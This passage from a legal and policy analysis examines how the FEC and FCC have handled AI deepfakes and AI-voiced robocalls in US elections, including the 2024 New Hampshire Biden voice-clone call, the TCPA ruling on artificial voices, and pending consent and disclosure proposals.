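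Public Citizen's argument makes a good case for outlawing such recordings, but it is less convincing as a reading of a statute about people who misrepresent themselves. Public Citizen acknowledged that its amendment would not address outside groups, but still considered the change an important first step.

### What the FEC decided

On September 19, 2024, the FEC declined to start a rulemaking. It explained in *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) that the statute already covered the fraud however it was committed, including with AI. The agency would deal with particular technologies case by case.

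The commissioners also adopted an interpretive rule, which states how the agency reads existing law and creates no new duty. The vote was 5-1, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, from the political consultants' association AAPC. The rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), puts AI-assisted media in the same category as forged signatures and altered documents. The legal question is whether someone fraudulently claims to act for another candidate or party.

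The rule binds neither the FEC nor the public. It also leaves open whether a deepfake of a candidate's words or actions is fraudulent misrepresentation (The Regulatory Review, *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*, 2024). Public Citizen had wanted the agency to settle that question. When the draft came out, Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, accused the FEC of preparing to "punt on a simple request" (Public Citizen, *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*).

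In *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard*, Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), Democratic commissioners who voted for the rule, called it "a small piece of the puzzle" and said they hoped Congress would pass something more comprehensive.

The statute would apply if a Senate candidate's campaign cloned its opponent's voice and sent voters a recording, apparently from the opponent's own campaign, in which she dropped out and asked people not to vote for her. The candidate's agents would be posing as a rival to take votes away from her, and the interpretive rule makes clear that using AI is no defense.

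If the campaign instead plays a fake recording of her in an ad under its own name, the answer is uncertain. Public Citizen would call that fraud, while Cooksey would leave her to sue for defamation in state court.

If a super PAC acting independently released a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, paragraph (a) would not apply, because the super PAC is neither a candidate nor a candidate's agent. Paragraph (b) would apply only if the group pretended to represent a candidate or party to raise money. The FEC could require a "paid for by" notice but could not punish the group for faking the bribe. Paragraph (a) probably would not cover the Talarico video either, since it came from a party committee and carried a label.

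### An agency without a quorum

Case-by-case enforcement requires enough commissioners to decide cases. The FEC has six seats and needs four votes for its main decisions. It has lacked a quorum since a commissioner left on April 30, 2025, according to its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026). The FEC filed the notice in federal court, in a lawsuit by Senate Majority PAC over the agency's alleged delay in acting on a complaint.

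Without a quorum, the FEC cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce campaign finance law, according to a Congressional Research Service report by Garrett (2025). The law stays in force, and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. President Trump named no new commissioners for more than nine months, then chose two Republicans in February 2026, as NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) reported.

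CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026) reported that the agency was down to two members by October. It could not penalize a campaign for a deepfake during the midterms, issue a binding opinion on whether a campaign's ad was legal, or act on the influencer petition. The FEC does not appear to have decided any case about a political deepfake before it lost its quorum, and there is no sign of a new petition on deceptive AI since then.

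The FEC may soon regain its quorum. The Senate Rules Committee advanced the nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in a party-line vote on December 1, 2026 (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on December 7 on a package of more than 100 nominees (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*).

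If the Senate confirms both, the FEC could again open investigations and issue advisory opinions, according to Perkins Coie's *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum*. It could also take up complaints about ads from the midterms. But major decisions require four votes and the FEC would have only four members, so its two Republicans and two Democrats would all have to agree. One of the Democrats, Lindenbaum, doubted in 2023 that the FEC had jurisdiction over deepfake ads.

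## The FCC: AI-voiced robocalls and disclosure in broadcast ads

The FCC moved faster than Congress or the FEC. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters heard what sounded like President Biden on the phone, telling them to "save" their votes for November. Within three weeks, the FCC had confirmed that a 1991 law on robocalls covers AI voices. It also proposed two sets of rules that year, one for AI calls and one for political ads on radio and television, but it does not appear to have finished either.

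### The New Hampshire call

In her April 2024 Brennan Center brief, Panditharatne described the call as the first known use of voice cloning at significant scale to deter Americans from voting. The fake audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning it. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, a Democrat running against Biden, but Phillips's campaign said it knew nothing about the calls. Kramer said he wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI, according to AP's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

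The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for faking the caller ID, not the voice. The calls displayed the phone number of a local Democrat who was helping Biden's write-in campaign. The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids callers to display a false number to defraud or harm people. The FCC also proposed a fine for Lingo Telecom, the carrier that transmitted the calls and vouched for the number. Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024, according to the National Law Review. Both penalties could have been the same if Kramer had used a human impressionist and the same false number.

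New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. Kramer had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not approved it. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can be sure that this argument persuaded them. Kramer also faced civil damages under federal law, according to AP.

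An older case shows why a rule about consent can be easier to enforce than one about deception. In 2020, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent robocalls to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could expose them to arrest and debt collection. AP reported that the FCC fined the two men about $5.1 million under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). The FCC only had to show that they had sent robocalls to cellphones without permission, not that the message was false or that they meant to keep anyone from voting.

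### The ruling of February 2024

The TCPA prohibits most calls to cellphones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has given prior express consent. The law exempts emergency calls and lets the FCC exempt others. On February 8, 2024, the FCC issued a declaratory ruling, an order that settles how existing law applies to a disputed case. The commissioners unanimously confirmed that the TCPA covers AI-generated voices, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

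The reasoning is that a software-generated voice is artificial, even if it perfectly copies a real person's, because nobody is speaking. The FCC also refused to exempt software that can talk with people as a live caller would.

The ruling still lets a campaign use a cloned voice in robocalls to people who have agreed to such calls. Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements* is therefore too broad when it describes the ruling as making robocalls with cloned voices illegal. The ruling also does not apply to a volunteer who reads a script written by a chatbot, because the voice is human, and it does not make a call illegal because its content is false.

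Violating the TCPA can still be expensive. People who receive an unlawful call can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. A campaign that made 100,000 unlawful calls could owe at least $50 million.

### Landlines and easy consent

Panditharatne treats the ruling as a clarification of existing law that leaves "substantial loopholes." One is that since 1992, the FCC has allowed noncommercial robocalls, including political ones, to home landlines without prior consent. Callers can now make no more than three such calls to a line in 30 days. They must also offer an automated way to opt out and keep a do-not-call list, as The Dispute Index explains.

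Americans over 65 use landlines disproportionately, and Panditharatne and colleagues add that this group is particularly vulnerable to deceptive schemes to suppress votes. The conditions on landline calls offer little protection against such schemes, because a single call is enough to mislead someone about Election Day.

The other loophole is that campaigns often infer consent when voters share their contact details, as long as the campaign has told them it will use the information for election outreach. Voters may not realize they have agreed to hear from a synthetic voice.

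Suppose a Senate campaign clones its candidate's voice, with her permission, for a robocall that truthfully reminds people to vote. The call is illegal if it goes to the cellphone of someone who has never dealt with the campaign. It is probably legal if the person wrote their cellphone number on a rally sign-up sheet that mentioned campaign calls. The sheet did not have to mention AI. The campaign can call a home landline without consent if it meets the FCC's conditions.

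Panditharatne wants lawmakers to require prior consent for political robocalls to landlines, which would change the result for the last two calls. The 2025 report asks Congress to do this, but the FCC created the exemption and could presumably narrow it without a new law.

But a rule that singled out political calls might face a constitutional challenge. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a TCPA exception for calls collecting government-backed debts because it favored some calls over others based on their content. If lawmakers ended the landline exemption only for political calls, campaigns could argue that the law treated political speech worse than other noncommercial speech. Lawmakers could avoid that problem by requiring consent for every noncommercial call with an AI voice, but that rule would also affect charities.

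For cellphones, Panditharatne wanted campaigns to give clear notice that they would use generative AI, and the voter's consent to "demonstrate comprehension" of it. A separate box on the rally sign-up sheet would provide the notice, but it is less clear how a campaign would prove that the person who checked the box understood the notice. The 2025 report still calls for specific consent to AI-generated content but drops the comprehension requirement.

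She also wanted lawmakers to require phone carriers and device manufacturers to install tools that detect AI voices and warn customers. This would help most against callers who ignore consent rules. But the software would have to analyze private calls as they happened, and it could mistake a disabled person's synthetic voice for a robocall. The 2025 report's robocall recommendations do not include such screening.

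### The unfinished proposal on AI calls

In August 2024, the FCC proposed rules that would have partly met what Panditharatne wanted on consent. Its *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) would define AI-generated calls and require callers to tell people when a call is AI-generated. Callers would also have to mention AI when asking for consent, according to *FCC Sets October Comment Deadlines on NPRM for AI-Generated Calls and Texts* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The consent requirement would also cover autodialed texts with AI-generated content.

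Panditharatne and colleagues asked the FCC to finish the rule and make clear that it covered political calls to cellphones as well as commercial ones. But the consent notice they described would tell people only that agreeing to robocalls included agreeing to AI-generated content. A voter willing to hear a recording of the candidate but not to talk to a machine would have to accept both or neither. The FCC did ask whether people should be able to refuse AI calls and still receive other robocalls, according to Manatt's *FCC Proposes AI Regulations*.

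The agency also asked whether disclosures specific to AI would add anything useful. They might not, since the TCPA already requires consent for recorded voices and a recorded human can lie as easily as a cloned voice can. Disclosures would be more useful when people might mistake the software for a person, or a cloned voice for the real candidate, though a dishonest caller would leave them out.

A court decision has since made the consent requirement legally riskier. In *Insurance Marketing Coalition v. FCC* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit threw out an FCC rule that would have required separate consent for each company's marketing robocalls. The judges held that the agency could not demand more than the ordinary meaning of "prior express consent." Opponents of an AI consent rule could make the same argument, especially if the rule required separate consent to AI voices. Congress could avoid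 the dispute by writing the requirement into the TCPA.

The comment period closed on October 25, 2024, less than two weeks before the presidential election. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner, became chairman the following January. As of December 2026, there is no sign that the FCC has adopted the rule.

### What the Supreme Court changed

The 2024 ruling on AI voices also carries less weight in court than it did when the FCC issued it. Many federal trial judges used to treat the agency's interpretations of the TCPA as binding in private lawsuits. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp.* (2025), a dispute over unwanted faxes, the Supreme Court held 6-3 that these interpretations do not bind trial judges, who must interpret the law themselves while giving appropriate respect to the agency's view. A voter who sues over an AI-voiced call can cite the FCC's ruling, but the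 judge does not have to follow it.

The FCC's main conclusion will probably hold up in court. An AI-generated voice is "artificial" in the everyday sense, and a judge could decide that without the agency's help. Nothing in the phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" limits it to crude technology, though a campaign might argue that in 1991 Congress was thinking of simple recorded messages, not software that can hold a conversation.

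The FCC's broad view of consent may be more vulnerable in court. In 1992 the agency said that people who knowingly give out their phone numbers have in effect agreed to receive calls there. A judge could decide that this implied consent is not "express" consent, which would narrow one of the loopholes Panditharatne describes without any new rule. If other judges accepted the FCC's view, campaigns would face different rules in different courts. The landline exemption is less vulnerable because the TCPA explicitly lets the FCC exempt noncommercial calls.

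### A request to drop the consent rule

On August 31, 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative group that was spending millions of dollars on the midterms, asked the FCC for an exemption that would run counter to Panditharatne's proposals. According to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), the exemption would let callers use artificial or recorded voices, including AI voices, in noncommercial political calls to cellphones without prior express consent.

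Club for Growth proposed the same conditions that apply to landlines. If the FCC agreed, the Senate campaign in the example could legally call the person who had never dealt with it. The exemption would also apply to every other campaign and political group. The three-call limit applies to each caller separately, so a voter in a close race could still receive many calls.

The group said AI calls would help it reach voters in more languages and make polling more accurate. Its president, David McIntosh, compared political calls to the automated messages people already get about package deliveries and doctor's appointments. He argued that talking to voters has at least as much constitutional protection as telling someone a package is on its way, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

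That is a reasonable complaint about a system that exempts calls by subject. But the political consultants in the 2020 Supreme Court case wanted the right to make political robocalls to cellphones, and the Court instead removed the exception for debt collectors and left the general restriction in place. There is also a practical difference, because someone who has ordered a package has a reason to expect a call about it.

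Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three active commissioners, warned that the change would "bring chaos so close to Election Day," as quoted in Reuters' *US agency considers allowing new AI political robocalls before election* (2026). Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told AP that the change could weaken a major deterrent, although some laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply. The privacy group EPIC argued that unwanted political calls are at least as disruptive as other unwanted calls.

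Panditharatne told AP that an AI system that talks with voters could make false promises about a candidate or manipulate people with inaccurate or incomplete information. She proposed labels for campaign chatbots because of the same concern. Consent would not prevent the problem, since a voter who agreed to the call could still be misled. But it would limit how many people a campaign could reach this way, and a voter who had knowingly agreed to talk to an AI might be more careful about believing it.

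An FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to move the petition toward an order and called the request for comments routine, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). The FCC does not appear to have ruled on the petition since.

### Disclosure in radio and television ads

In July 2024 the FCC's commissioners also voted 3-2 along party lines to propose that radio and television stations ask political advertisers whether their ads contained AI-generated content. If an advertiser said yes, the station would have to disclose this on air in standard language and in the public file of political ads it already keeps. Cable and satellite services would have similar duties.

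Three of Panditharatne's colleagues, Daniel Weiner, Yasmin Abusaif and Eric Petry, supported the plan in a comment for the Brennan Center (2024). They cited her 2023 essay, but she did not sign the comment. Their main criticism was that the FCC's definition of AI-generated content was both too broad and too narrow.

The FCC's proposal was too broad because it covered AI-made depictions of people and events whether or not they misled anyone. A truthful ad with a computer-generated crowd would carry the same notice as one with a forged confession. Weiner, Abusaif and Petry wanted to require the notice only for content that would mislead a reasonable viewer, nearly the same test that Panditharatne and colleagues later proposed to Congress.

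The definition was too narrow because people can make convincing fakes without generative AI, using Photoshop or dubbing software. The comment therefore suggested a notice saying that the message had been substantially manipulated "by artificial intelligence or other technical means."

Stations would have to rely on what advertisers told them, so the Center proposed that each station keep a policy requiring advertisers to disclose manipulation truthfully when asked. A station could cite the policy if an advertiser lied, but the policy would not help it detect the lie. The Center thought the extra work would be minor because stations already identify sponsors and keep records of political ads.

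Opponents said the FCC had no authority to do this. Cooksey, the FEC's chair, argued that Congress had given his agency exclusive responsibility for disclaimers on campaign ads. Carr, who voted against the proposal, agreed that the FCC lacked authority and warned that a rule for broadcasters but not online platforms would confuse voters. The same fake could run with a warning on a local station and without one on YouTube, and viewers might take the missing warning as a sign that the online version was real.

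Weiner, Abusaif and Petry replied that the FCC had long imposed its own safeguards on political ads alongside the FEC's. They also pointed out that the FEC's interpretive rule, adopted the day they filed their comment, would not cover the vast majority of the ads in question. That gap was a good argument that voters needed a rule, but it did not show that Congress had authorized the FCC to write one. The history of shared regulation helps their case more, but federal statutes specifically support the duties to identify sponsors and keep political files, while a duty to disclose AI would rest on the FCC's more general powers over broadcasting.

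Cooksey also opposed an FEC rule, so his position would have left both the FCC and the FEC without a rule on deceptive AI in ads. That position is consistent if only Congress can act.

The FCC did not finish the rule before the 2024 election. Adoption became less likely when Carr became chairman, and there is no sign that the agency has adopted the rule since. In the 2025 report, Panditharatne and colleagues said the proposed public-file requirement was similar to the one they wanted for online platforms.

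Some states had left it to the FCC to regulate broadcasters. Michigan, for example, requires political ads to disclose their use of AI but doesn't penalize stations that are paid to run them. Because the FCC never adopted its rule, stations there could carry AI ads during the 2026 midterms without the FCC requiring them to ask whether the ads were fake.
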